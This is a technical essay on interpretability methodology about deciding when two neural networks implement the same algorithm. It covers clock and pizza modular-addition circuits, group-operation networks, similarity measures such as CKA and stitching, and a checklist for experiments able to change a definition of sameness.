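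Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, proposes ordering algorithms instead of sorting programs into separate classes. Any program that implements the subtracting version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the dividing version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse is false, because a program can find remainders in other ways. A program therefore implements several algorithms, some more abstract than others. For two networks, we can ask which algorithms both implement and which only one does. Two networks that implement the same algorithm can still differ in ways that matter.

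### What counts as a basic step?

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a way to decide how finely to tell algorithms apart. He called two systems strongly equivalent if they go through the same steps, where a step is an operation that the system's fixed machinery performs as a unit. If division is one such operation, the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm are different. For 12 and 1,200, the first needs one division and the second needs 99 subtractions.

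Pylyshyn used timing as evidence about people's mental steps, since two systems that follow the same steps should slow down on the same problems. Timing helps little with a standard network, which does the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given length. It is also unclear whether to treat a single multiplication, a unit, an attention head or a whole layer as the network's basic step. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of a program's steps, but this definition also requires deciding what to record.

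A network's components can still suggest how finely to tell algorithms apart. Attention can multiply two quantities that depend on the input, while a ReLU layer easily computes absolute values. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to distinguish two ways of adding.

### The clock and the pizza

Their networks learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by $p = 59$. Many of the networks placed the numbers around circles. On one such circle, the number $a$ is at

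$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k/p,$$

where the whole number $k$, the frequency, determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are.

The clock procedure, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the angles of $a$ and $b$. This requires multiplication, because $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$. The pizza procedure takes the point midway between $E_a$ and $E_b$, which is

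$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

It then recovers the full angle from absolute values, using the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. The two procedures give each possible answer $c$ the scores

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both give 1. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is 0.26 radii from the centre, and the midpoint between 6 and 7 is 0.97 radii from it, on the same line but on the opposite side. The clock procedure gives both answers with equal confidence. The pizza procedure gives the answer to 10 + 3 with much less confidence, and it can't compute 10 + 4 because those numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre.

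Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer whose attention was fixed at a constant with a standard one. They used two main measurements:

- Gradient symmetricity asks whether a small change to $E_a$ affects a score in the same way as the same change to $E_b$. It should be 1 for the pizza, which depends only on the sum of the two positions. It was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the standard one.
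- Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by its spread over all pairs. It should be low for the pizza, whose confidence depends on that difference. It was 0.17 in the constant-attention network and 0.85 in the standard one.

They also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and fitted both formulas to its scores. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The clock formula would explain $(2/\pi)^2/\tfrac12 \approx 81\%$ of the variance even for a perfect pizza, because the average of $|\cos|$ over a full turn is $2/\pi$ and the average of $\cos^2$ is ½. The 75% is therefore not evidence of a partial clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also gives the 81% figure and warns that variance explained can't distinguish the two procedures alone.

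Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the learned attention a network kept, producing a chain of networks from one type to the other, much like the one from mergesort to insertion sort. Both measurements changed quite sharply along the chain, which suggests that the distinction is not arbitrary. But some networks fell in between and may use both procedures. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, so neither procedure describes most of them.

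### One abstract algorithm for both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem lets you find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A network that works with remainders after division by 59 can't split the problem this way, because 59 is prime. But it can use sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle. On the circle with frequency 17, for example, a step of 7 goes around twice and then 1/59 of a turn further, so 0, 7 and 14 are neighbours. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset.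 Each frequency gives high scores to a different set containing the right answer, and adding up the scores picks out the number that all the sets share.

They found that the total input to most first-layer units, in both types of network, is close to

$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi'),$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are constants. Replacing the units with fitted waves mostly left accuracy unchanged. They also proved that a few frequencies suffice. By their bound, with randomly chosen frequencies, four are enough for an even chance that the right answer beats every other by more than a tenth of the highest possible score when the modulus is 59. For a modulus of 59,000, nine are enough. In trained networks of both types, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

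These results are consistent with the formulas of Zhong and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues say that very different clock or pizza circuits can compute the same features, just as one program can search a graph using a linked list and another using a queue. The verdict on whether the circuits share an algorithm changed mainly because McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, whereas the names "clock" and "pizza" originally referred to what a circuit does with one frequency. In Seiller's terms, clock and pizza networks both implement the abstract algorithm, and each also implements a more detailed one that the other does not.

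The abstract algorithm is also rather permissive, because the definition of an approximate coset allows sets of almost any size, and any wave-shaped unit with a ReLU is active on such a set. So the evidence for the algorithm comes mostly from the shape of the waves and the number of frequencies, which could both have turned out differently.

### New measurements of the same networks

Later in 2025, some of the same researchers made a stronger claim based on new data. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In each, they took the first-layer units that shared a frequency and recorded their inputs for every pair of numbers. If the standard network had already added the angles, the points should have formed a circle. They formed a filled disc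 in both networks, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. The disc has the coordinates

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb),$$

which are twice those of the pizza's midpoint.

This time the measurements changed the conclusion, because they count against the claim that the standard network has a pure clock at that layer, at the same level of description that Zhong and colleagues used. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found further support in hundreds of other networks. They recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most, and compared the resulting distributions using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The two types of transformer were at most about 0.03 apart, while both were 0.17 to 0.21 from networks that received the two positions side by side instead of added together.

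But the older measurements still show a difference. On the same kind of distance, the two types of transformer were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity and 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance, although neither measurement classified every network correctly. Some units in the standard networks carried an additional wave in $a+b$, which requires multiplication. Both types seem to use the disc, but the standard one also seems to do some multiplication, so they are "the same algorithm" only if that multiplication is treated as a detail.

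The new data also weaken distance irrelevance as evidence of a clock. The networks that received the positions side by side also score high on it, but their first layer holds all four coordinates $(\cos wa, \sin wa, \cos wb, \sin wb)$, which form a torus. The values of 0.976 to 0.990 that *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports for its networks therefore rule out a pizza-like output but don't establish that the networks add angles.

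Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count even the torus networks as part of a universal solution, because a linear map turns the torus into the disc. The map can't be reversed, because (3, 5) and (5, 3) are different points on the torus but the same point on the disc. Whether this difference matters again depends on the level at which algorithms are compared, so more measurements of the two shapes won't settle it.

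### Group multiplication and guarantees of accuracy

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third and a way to undo the combination. The 120 permutations of five objects form another group, where combining two permutations means doing one after the other. Researchers have trained networks to predict the result of combining two permutations, and have disagreed about how the networks do it.

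Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure becomes the clock. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues (2024) analysed networks trained in the same way and concluded that they use cosets instead. For example, the permutations that send object 1 to position 3 form a coset. If one permutation moves an object from position 1 to 3 and the next moves it from 3 to 5, the combination moves it from 1 to 5. Several such facts together identify the combined permutation.

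Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, compared explanations by the accuracy they could guarantee. Testing all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives a network's accuracy, but an explanation should allow a quicker proof because it describes what the weights do for many pairs at once. The proof must also account for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation implies that the right answer leads by 5 points. If the unexplained part of the weights can reduce that lead by at most 3, the network must be right. If it could reduce the lead by 8, the explanation guarantees nothing, even if the network is never wrong.

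Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. With their own account, which combines elements of both, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks in about a third of the time it would take to test every pair.

This criterion could decide between the accounts because it doesn't presuppose either matrices or cosets. It also penalises omissions, which a test of selected variables may not do. Even if two accounts each predict some interventions correctly, one that misses much of what the weights do will leave a large part unexplained. Still, failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. The criterion also favours detailed explanations, because a very abstract one contains too little information about the weights to support any guarantee.

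### When several circuits and algorithms fit

Some networks fit more than one description even at a fixed level. Sun and Toneva cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found in small networks that one circuit (the part of a network that performs a task) can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits. This happens whether researchers first find a circuit and then interpret it, or first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network.

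We can check by hand how this happens in the earlier network, which runs XOR networks A and B side by side and averages their outputs. It has four hidden units, so there are 16 ways to choose which units to keep. If we delete the others and read any output above ¼ as a 1, six choices still give the right answer on all four inputs. The two minimal choices among these are A's pair of units and B's pair.

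Each minimal circuit also has two logical interpretations. A's units are never both active on a real input, so we can say that the output is 1 when either unit is active, or that it is 1 when exactly one is. B's pair has a similar ambiguity. The network therefore has four explanations that all fit its ordinary behaviour perfectly.

An intervention removes part of the ambiguity. If we run the network on (0, 1) but set A's first unit to the value it has on (1, 0), both of A's units are active. The output is still above ¼, so the correct description is "either" rather than "exactly one". But we can't use an intervention to decide whether A's circuit or B's is the real one, because the network contains both, and it would be a mistake to ask for a single explanation here.

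### Does an algorithm have to be short?

Sun and Toneva describe an interpretation as a "succinct algorithmic process", and many researchers agree that an explanation should be short. This requirement rules out some bad candidates, such as a table of all 3,481 sums in the modulo-59 task, which takes about 20,000 bits, far more than the clock and pizza formulas. A long enough list of special cases can describe any network, so a description that fits is not very informative unless its length is limited.

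However, we can't choose the level by length alone. The shortest description of every successful network is "add the numbers and take the remainder", which leaves out all the inner steps. Length also depends on which operations we take as basic. The dividing version of Euclid's algorithm is shorter to write only if we don't have to explain how to find a remainder. In the XOR network, both minimal circuits have two units, so we can't choose between them by counting units.

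A shorter description can also be less accurate. Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right when they kept only one of its six circles, 91.4% when they kept three, and 100% when they kept all six. But a description with all six includes circles that contribute little. Experiments can measure how much accuracy each circle adds, but they can't determine how much added accuracy justifies a longer description. Wu and colleagues' criterion handles this trade-off better than a simple limit on length, because it includes both the strength of the guarantee and the time needed to prove it.

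### Which choices can an experiment inform?

Experiments can test whether a distinction between two procedures predicts anything else about the networks. For example, the clock and pizza formulas predict different errors if we remove every circle except the one with frequency 17. The pizza should do worst when the two numbers differ by 26 or 33, because such numbers are almost opposite each other on that circle. The clock's accuracy should not depend on the difference. Zhong and colleagues saw this pattern when they isolated circles. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences, while the standard network's accuracy did not vary with the difference.

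That was only one network of each type. A stronger test would be to train 100 networks with varying amounts of learned attention, measure each one's gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, and then leave each with only its strongest circle. If the two measurements are better than the circle's frequency at predicting which sums fail, anyone who wants to shrink these networks has a reason to distinguish clocks from pizzas. If they aren't, the abstract algorithm is detailed enough for that purpose.

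Neither result should matter to someone who wants to know how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus, because the abstract algorithm already predicts this for both types. Distinguishing the types only makes the description longer for this purpose.

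## Recognising an experiment that cannot change the definition

An experiment on two networks can be careful, expensive and correct without giving a reason to prefer one definition of sameness over another. Researchers can check for all six signs of this problem before running the experiment. Many studies that show one of these signs had a different aim, so a sign doesn't mean that the study failed.

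### Every definition predicts the same result

Suppose a researcher compares a network with a copy whose units are in a different order. The CKA is 1, stitching loses no accuracy, and every interchange intervention that works in one network has a counterpart in the other. All three views predict this, so the result can't favour any of them.

The strength of a result is its probability if one definition is better for the purpose, divided by its probability if the rival is better. If each possible result has the same probability under both definitions, every result has a strength of 1 and the expected information gain is zero. Researchers can check for this by writing down what each definition predicts for each pair of networks and looking for pairs on which the predictions differ.

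A test can separate two measures on one kind of network but not on another. Kornblith and colleagues tested whether a measure could match a layer in one network to the corresponding layer in a network with a different random start. This layer-matching test helped CKA replace CCA as the usual measure. In small image networks, linear CKA was almost always right and CCA did no better than guessing. They also ran the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, recording activations at four points in each sublayer. Each transformer had 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

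| Point in the sublayer | Linear CKA | CCA (squared) |
|---|---|---|
| After normalising the activations | 78.6% | 87.8% |
| After rescaling each unit | 95.6% | 87.8% |
| After the attention or feedforward step | 86.0% | 95.3% |
| After adding the result to the sublayer's input | 73.6% | 95.2% |

Both measures pass easily, and CCA does better at three of the four points. Someone who had tested only transformers would have had no reason to switch to CKA. Running a pilot on two or three networks of the intended kind takes little compute and shows whether a test can separate the candidates on such networks.

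### The ground truth comes from one of the candidates

A definition passes a test automatically if the experimenter used that definition to decide the right answers. Sun and Toneva's experiment with permutation detectors has this problem when used as evidence for the third view, because the experimenters used matching interventions to decide which networks shared an algorithm.

In one part of *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure circuit size in three Qwen2.5 language models that recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. Circuit size is the smallest number of attention heads whose activations, when swapped in from another prompt, make the model give that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. It was two heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion. The three models therefore count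 as the same on this task if sameness is defined by outputs, but not if it is defined by circuit size.

He and colleagues then repeated the swaps on new prompts, and every set of heads they had certified passed again. This confirms, as intended, that the measurements were not flukes. It can't show that circuit size is a better definition than equal outputs, because success in the swaps defines circuit size. An outside criterion might be how retraining each model to name a country's largest city instead of its capital changes its other answers.

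A milder version of the problem occurs when the ground truth depends on an assumption that conflicts with a candidate definition. In the layer-matching test, the right answers come from the networks' architecture, on the assumption that layers correspond across seeds. This is fair to both CKA and CCA, but less fair to stitching. Hernandez and colleagues found that a late layer of one network could often replace an early layer of another, so several layers might tie for the best match under stitching, and most of these would count as errors. Stitching may be too permissive, or those layers may really be interchangeable, but we can't use this test to decide which, because it assumes the answer. Kornblith and colleagues called their test a sanity check and described measuring similarity between representations as "an ill-defined problem", so they were not claiming to have settled the definition.

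Researchers can check whether an experiment could change the definition by listing every step that decides which pairs of computations count as the same, and then describing a result that would count against each candidate definition. If the experiment can't produce such a result for one of the definitions, it can't test that definition.

### Two proxies agree only with each other

Two similarity scores can correlate because both respond to something like a layer's depth, so their correlation doesn't show that either measures whether two internal computations are the same.

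Even a high correlation guarantees little. Suppose two scores correlate at 0.8, and the second correlates at 0.6 with an outcome that someone cares about. The first score's correlation with that outcome must then lie in the range

$$0.8\times 0.6 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.6^2)} = 0.48 \pm 0.48,$$

which runs from 0 to 0.96.

Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, train a network to predict similarity scores from other networks' weights. Their method, PARIS, represents a network's computation up to a chosen layer as a graph of connected units. It takes two such graphs and predicts how similar the two layers' activations would be, without running either network. PARIS is trained to match scores calculated from activations, including two forms of CKA and a measure of nearest-neighbour agreement. Lin and colleagues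 tested it by correlating its predictions with the calculated scores for networks not used in training.

Even a perfect correlation would show only that PARIS can substitute for CKA, including its errors. If CKA fails to detect the loss of a small component that a network needs, PARIS will learn the same error. This is not a flaw in the study, which takes the scores as given and tests whether they can be obtained another way.

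One of its experiments does go beyond proxies. Lin and colleagues considered 20 ways of stitching the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, and each selection method had to choose five before any stitches were trained. PARIS's choices lost less accuracy than those of the other methods with the same budget, although its training had included no stitching results. The version of PARIS that processes the two graphs together predicted the proxy scores better than the version that processes them separately, but the separate version chose better stitches on one of the two image datasets.

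The same set-up could compare similarity measures. Researchers would rank the 20 connections by each calculated score and see which score puts the best stitches highest. This would be a fair comparison of CKA and nearest neighbours for anyone who wants to combine networks, but not of the first and second views, because successful stitching is the second view's test.

A quick check is whether the plan includes an outcome that people would care about even if similarity measures didn't exist, such as whether an edit works. If it doesn't, the experiment can only compare proxies.

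### Later choices can absorb any result

Because of Duhem's problem, a definition's supporters can always keep it when its prediction fails and blame the layer, the maps, the inputs or the threshold instead.

Sometimes a definition does poorly because of the choice of layer, as may have happened with CKA in Friedman and colleagues' bracket-matching networks. But freedom to change the layer and other settings can also make a worthless definition look good. With 12 layers, three classes of map, two sets of inputs and three thresholds, there are 216 versions of a definition to try. Suppose each version's verdicts are coin flips, and the experiment has ten pairs of networks. Any one version has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine pairs right. If the versions were independent, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 90%. Real versions resemble one another, so the actual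 chance is lower, but still above 1%.

Results from He and colleagues show how much a threshold can matter. They studied five copies of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seeds, on the task with sentences about John and Mary. The best pair of heads in each copy passed between 90.5% and 97.5% of the swaps. All five copies have circuits of two heads at a threshold of 90%, but two need a third head at 95%. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing these numbers could report either that seeds affect the size of the circuit or that they don't.

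The remedy is to fix these choices before collecting the test data. When He and colleagues went on to larger models, they used a search and a pilot run to propose sets of heads and estimate how often swaps would succeed. They then wrote down each claim, its threshold, the sets of heads it concerned and the expected number of trials before collecting the new trials that would test it. They tested 223 claims and certified 220. The three failures make the other results more credible, because the researchers could not have made those claims pass by changing the threshold.

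Researchers who don't know in advance which layers to compare can include the search over layers in the chance baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) did this for the evidence that representations converge as models become more capable. Huh and colleagues had compared every layer of a vision model with every layer of a language model and reported the highest score. That score can rise without any convergence, because wider layers have a higher CKA by chance when there are few inputs, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to take the maximum.

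Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models, and corrected for both effects:

1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and take the highest, $T$.
2. Shuffle the images so that they no longer match the captions, using the same shuffle for every layer, and take the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, and find the level $\tau$ that the highest score exceeds only 5% of the time.
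4. Report $(T-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $T$ is below $\tau$.

The correction can reverse a ranking. If two large models score 0.60 and their chance level is 0.55, the corrected score is 0.11. If two small models score 0.40 and their chance level is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.25.

After the correction, the correlation between vision-language linear CKA and the ranking of the language models by capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For agreement about each input's ten nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The chance level of this agreement is only 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the layers are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours but not about the distances between them. They present this as refining Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, not refuting it. *What Converges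 in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. It gives a pair of inputs less weight when the models disagree about how similar they are. Larger vision models generally align better under a tolerant version of this rule, but the pattern weakens as the rule becomes stricter.

These results count against one measure, the uncorrected maximum of CKA, because it can give high scores to unrelated data. They can't show whether neighbours or distances are the right things to compare. Someone who cares about distances can say that the models have not converged, and someone who cares about neighbours can say that they have, because both conclusions are consistent with the measurements. Even the finding about CKA depends on how the layer is chosen, since Shi and colleagues found that the correction did not reverse the trend when they fixed the layer in advance.

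An outside criterion would also help here. For each of the 204 pairs of models, researchers could fit a linear map from caption activations to image activations on half the data, then count how often the map picks the right image for a new caption. If neighbour agreement predicted this success rate better than CKA did, people who search for images by caption would have a reason to prefer it.

One way to check whether a planned experiment could change the definition is to ask someone who favours that definition which result would make them give it up. If they would first want to try another layer, the plan should either include that layer or rule it out.

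### The result is too weak to reverse the preference

Suppose a researcher believes, at odds of 9 to 1, that interventions predict the effects of edits better than CKA does. An experiment then gives a result that is three times as probable if CKA is the better predictor. The new odds are

$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1}{3} = \frac{3}{1},$$

so the researcher's confidence in interventions falls from 90% to 75%, but the preference stays the same. A single result would need a strength of more than 9 to reverse it. Two independent results of strength 3 would make the odds even, and a third would make them 3 to 1 in favour of CKA. A weak experiment can therefore be worth doing as part of a series, but not if nobody intends to run the rest.

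Changing a definition also has drawbacks, so people may want more than a slight advantage before they switch. Moving from odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the current definition to 9 to 1 in favour of a rival takes evidence with a total strength of 81. In the retraining experiment with GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, each task that only one of the two definitions predicts correctly has a strength of 4, and these strengths multiply. The rival would have to predict four more tasks correctly than the current definition, because a lead of three gives a strength of only 64, while a lead of four gives 256.

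The usual practice of measuring a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and checking whether it exceeds the threshold can give weaker evidence than it seems to. He and colleagues applied this check to claims that were false by half a percentage point, and it accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Even if the check always accepted true claims, a pass with 100 prompts would have a strength of at most $1/0.38 \approx 2.6$, which would reduce odds of 9 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. With 2,000 prompts, the limit is about 6, which would reduce the same odds to about 1.4 to 1. A test that always accepts true claims and accepts these false ones at most 5% of the time has a strength of at least 20, enough to reverse the preference. The evidence is stronger against claims that are false by a wider margin.

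Calculating the new odds for every possible result shows whether the experiment could make anyone act differently. If it couldn't, it needs more pairs of networks or pairs on which the definitions disagree more sharply. The answer depends on people's starting odds. The same result of strength 3 would reverse the preference of someone who began at 2 to 1.

### No finite experiment can separate the candidates

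More trials can strengthen a weak result only if each one provides some evidence. He and colleagues built two small networks for which certain trials provide none.

Both networks have four units that are either on or off. In the recurrent network, each unit is meant to switch on when an odd number of the other three are on, and it follows this rule 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the unit. The second network is a feedforward chain. Its first unit is on or off with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets the first unit of either network, waits for two updates, and then reads the output, which is the first unit of the recurrent network or the third unit of the chain.

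In the recurrent network, the starting state of each of the other three units enters the calculation twice and cancels out, while the starting state of the first unit enters three times and survives. Allowing for the random errors, the output equals the input with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1 + 0.56\times 0.60\times 0.66\times 0.70) \approx 0.578.$$

Each factor is twice a unit's reliability minus one. The chain's output equals its input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability $0.697^2 + 0.303^2 \approx 0.578$. The exact values are also equal, and they are the same from all 16 starting states.

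The two networks differ in their integrated information, a quantity from a contested theory of consciousness. Roughly, it measures how much less a system constrains its own past and future states after it is cut into parts in the least damaging way. The chain has an integrated information of 0, because nothing feeds into its first unit and so cutting that unit's incoming connections loses nothing. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits. The networks are therefore the same under a definition based on input and output at this delay, but different under one based on integrated information. An experimenter could not tell the networks apart with any number of trials of this kind, so these trials could never show whether the difference matters.

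He and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Let $D^*$ be the average evidence per trial that distinguishes the actual network from the closest one for which a claim would be false, with the experimenter using the available kinds of trial as well as possible. If a test wrongly accepts claims with probability at most $\alpha$ and is certain to accept this one eventually, the average number of trials it needs is at least

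$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the numerator is about 3. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough.

The limit depends on what the experimenter is allowed to do. Recording one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. Timing can also reveal the difference. The probabilities for the first unit of the recurrent network, read after one update, and the second unit of the chain differ by as much as 0.48. "No finite experiment" therefore means no finite experiment restricted to the original access. He and colleagues also prove that for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a feedforward twin with the same behaviour at that delay, so waiting longer is not a general solution.

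Recording only some of the units may not be enough either. If the experimenter can record only three of the four units in a network of this kind, networks whose integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical one-update recordings, and collecting more such recordings doesn't help distinguish the networks.

Thresholds cause a related problem, because a test needs more swaps the closer the true rate is to the threshold. Showing that a set of heads passes more than 90% of swaps, at the 5% significance level, takes at least about 5,200 swaps on average if the true rate is 91%, and about 21,000 if it is 90.5%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of swaps needed, and at exactly 90% the claim can't be established at all. In two of the GPT-2 copies, the best pairs of heads had success rates of 97.5% and 90.5%. The typical test needed 391 swaps for the first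 and 72,728 for the second. Similarly, trials can establish that any difference between two noisy networks is smaller than a stated tolerance, but not that the networks behave exactly alike, because a difference too small to detect would make that claim false.

One way to check a plan is to try to construct two networks that the definitions classify differently but that would produce the same data. If such networks exist, the experiment needs another recording, intervention or delay. If the definitions would still disagree when every possible recording, intervention and later outcome was the same, no experiment can decide between them, and people can choose whichever is simpler to use.

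### What such studies are still good for

An experiment that can't change the definition may still make a measure more trustworthy. Gröger and colleagues corrected similarity scores so that independent random data scored zero at every width they tried. A corrected score above zero is therefore evidence of similarity, even when two models differ in size. The layer-matching test can help to choose a measure's settings. For example, one version of CKA has a setting for how much it emphasises small distances, and Kornblith and colleagues found that it identified 80.6% of layers with the strongest emphasis and 99.3% with the weakest.

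Tests with a known answer also catch mistakes. In the table of transformer results, CCA has the same accuracy before and after the network rescales each unit. CCA ignores such rescaling, so any difference would have pointed to an error in the code. Linear CKA without its denominator identified only 22.2% of layers in the image networks, so leaving out the normalisation would be a serious bug, which this test would expose.

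Faster measurements can make better experiments possible. Once researchers have trained PARIS and converted the networks into graphs, it compares a pair of layers about 37 times faster than direct calculation and uses about one eleventh of the peak memory. Researchers could use it to search thousands of networks for pairs on which two similarity measures disagree. They would then have to calculate the real scores for those pairs, because some of the apparent disagreements would be errors in PARIS's predictions. It also helps to know in advance how many swaps an experiment will need. He and colleagues predicted a range for the number each claim would need, and the actual number fell within it for 89% of the certified claims.

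### Checklist

Before running an experiment to choose between definitions, answer these questions in writing:

1. On which pairs of networks do the definitions predict different results?
2. Could each definition fail, given how the right answers were decided?
3. Which measured outcome would matter to someone who had never heard of similarity measures?
4. Which layer, maps, inputs and threshold will the experiment use, and which result would make a supporter give up the definition?
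5. What would the odds be after the most extreme result, and would anyone then act differently?
6. Could two networks that the definitions classify differently produce exactly the same data?
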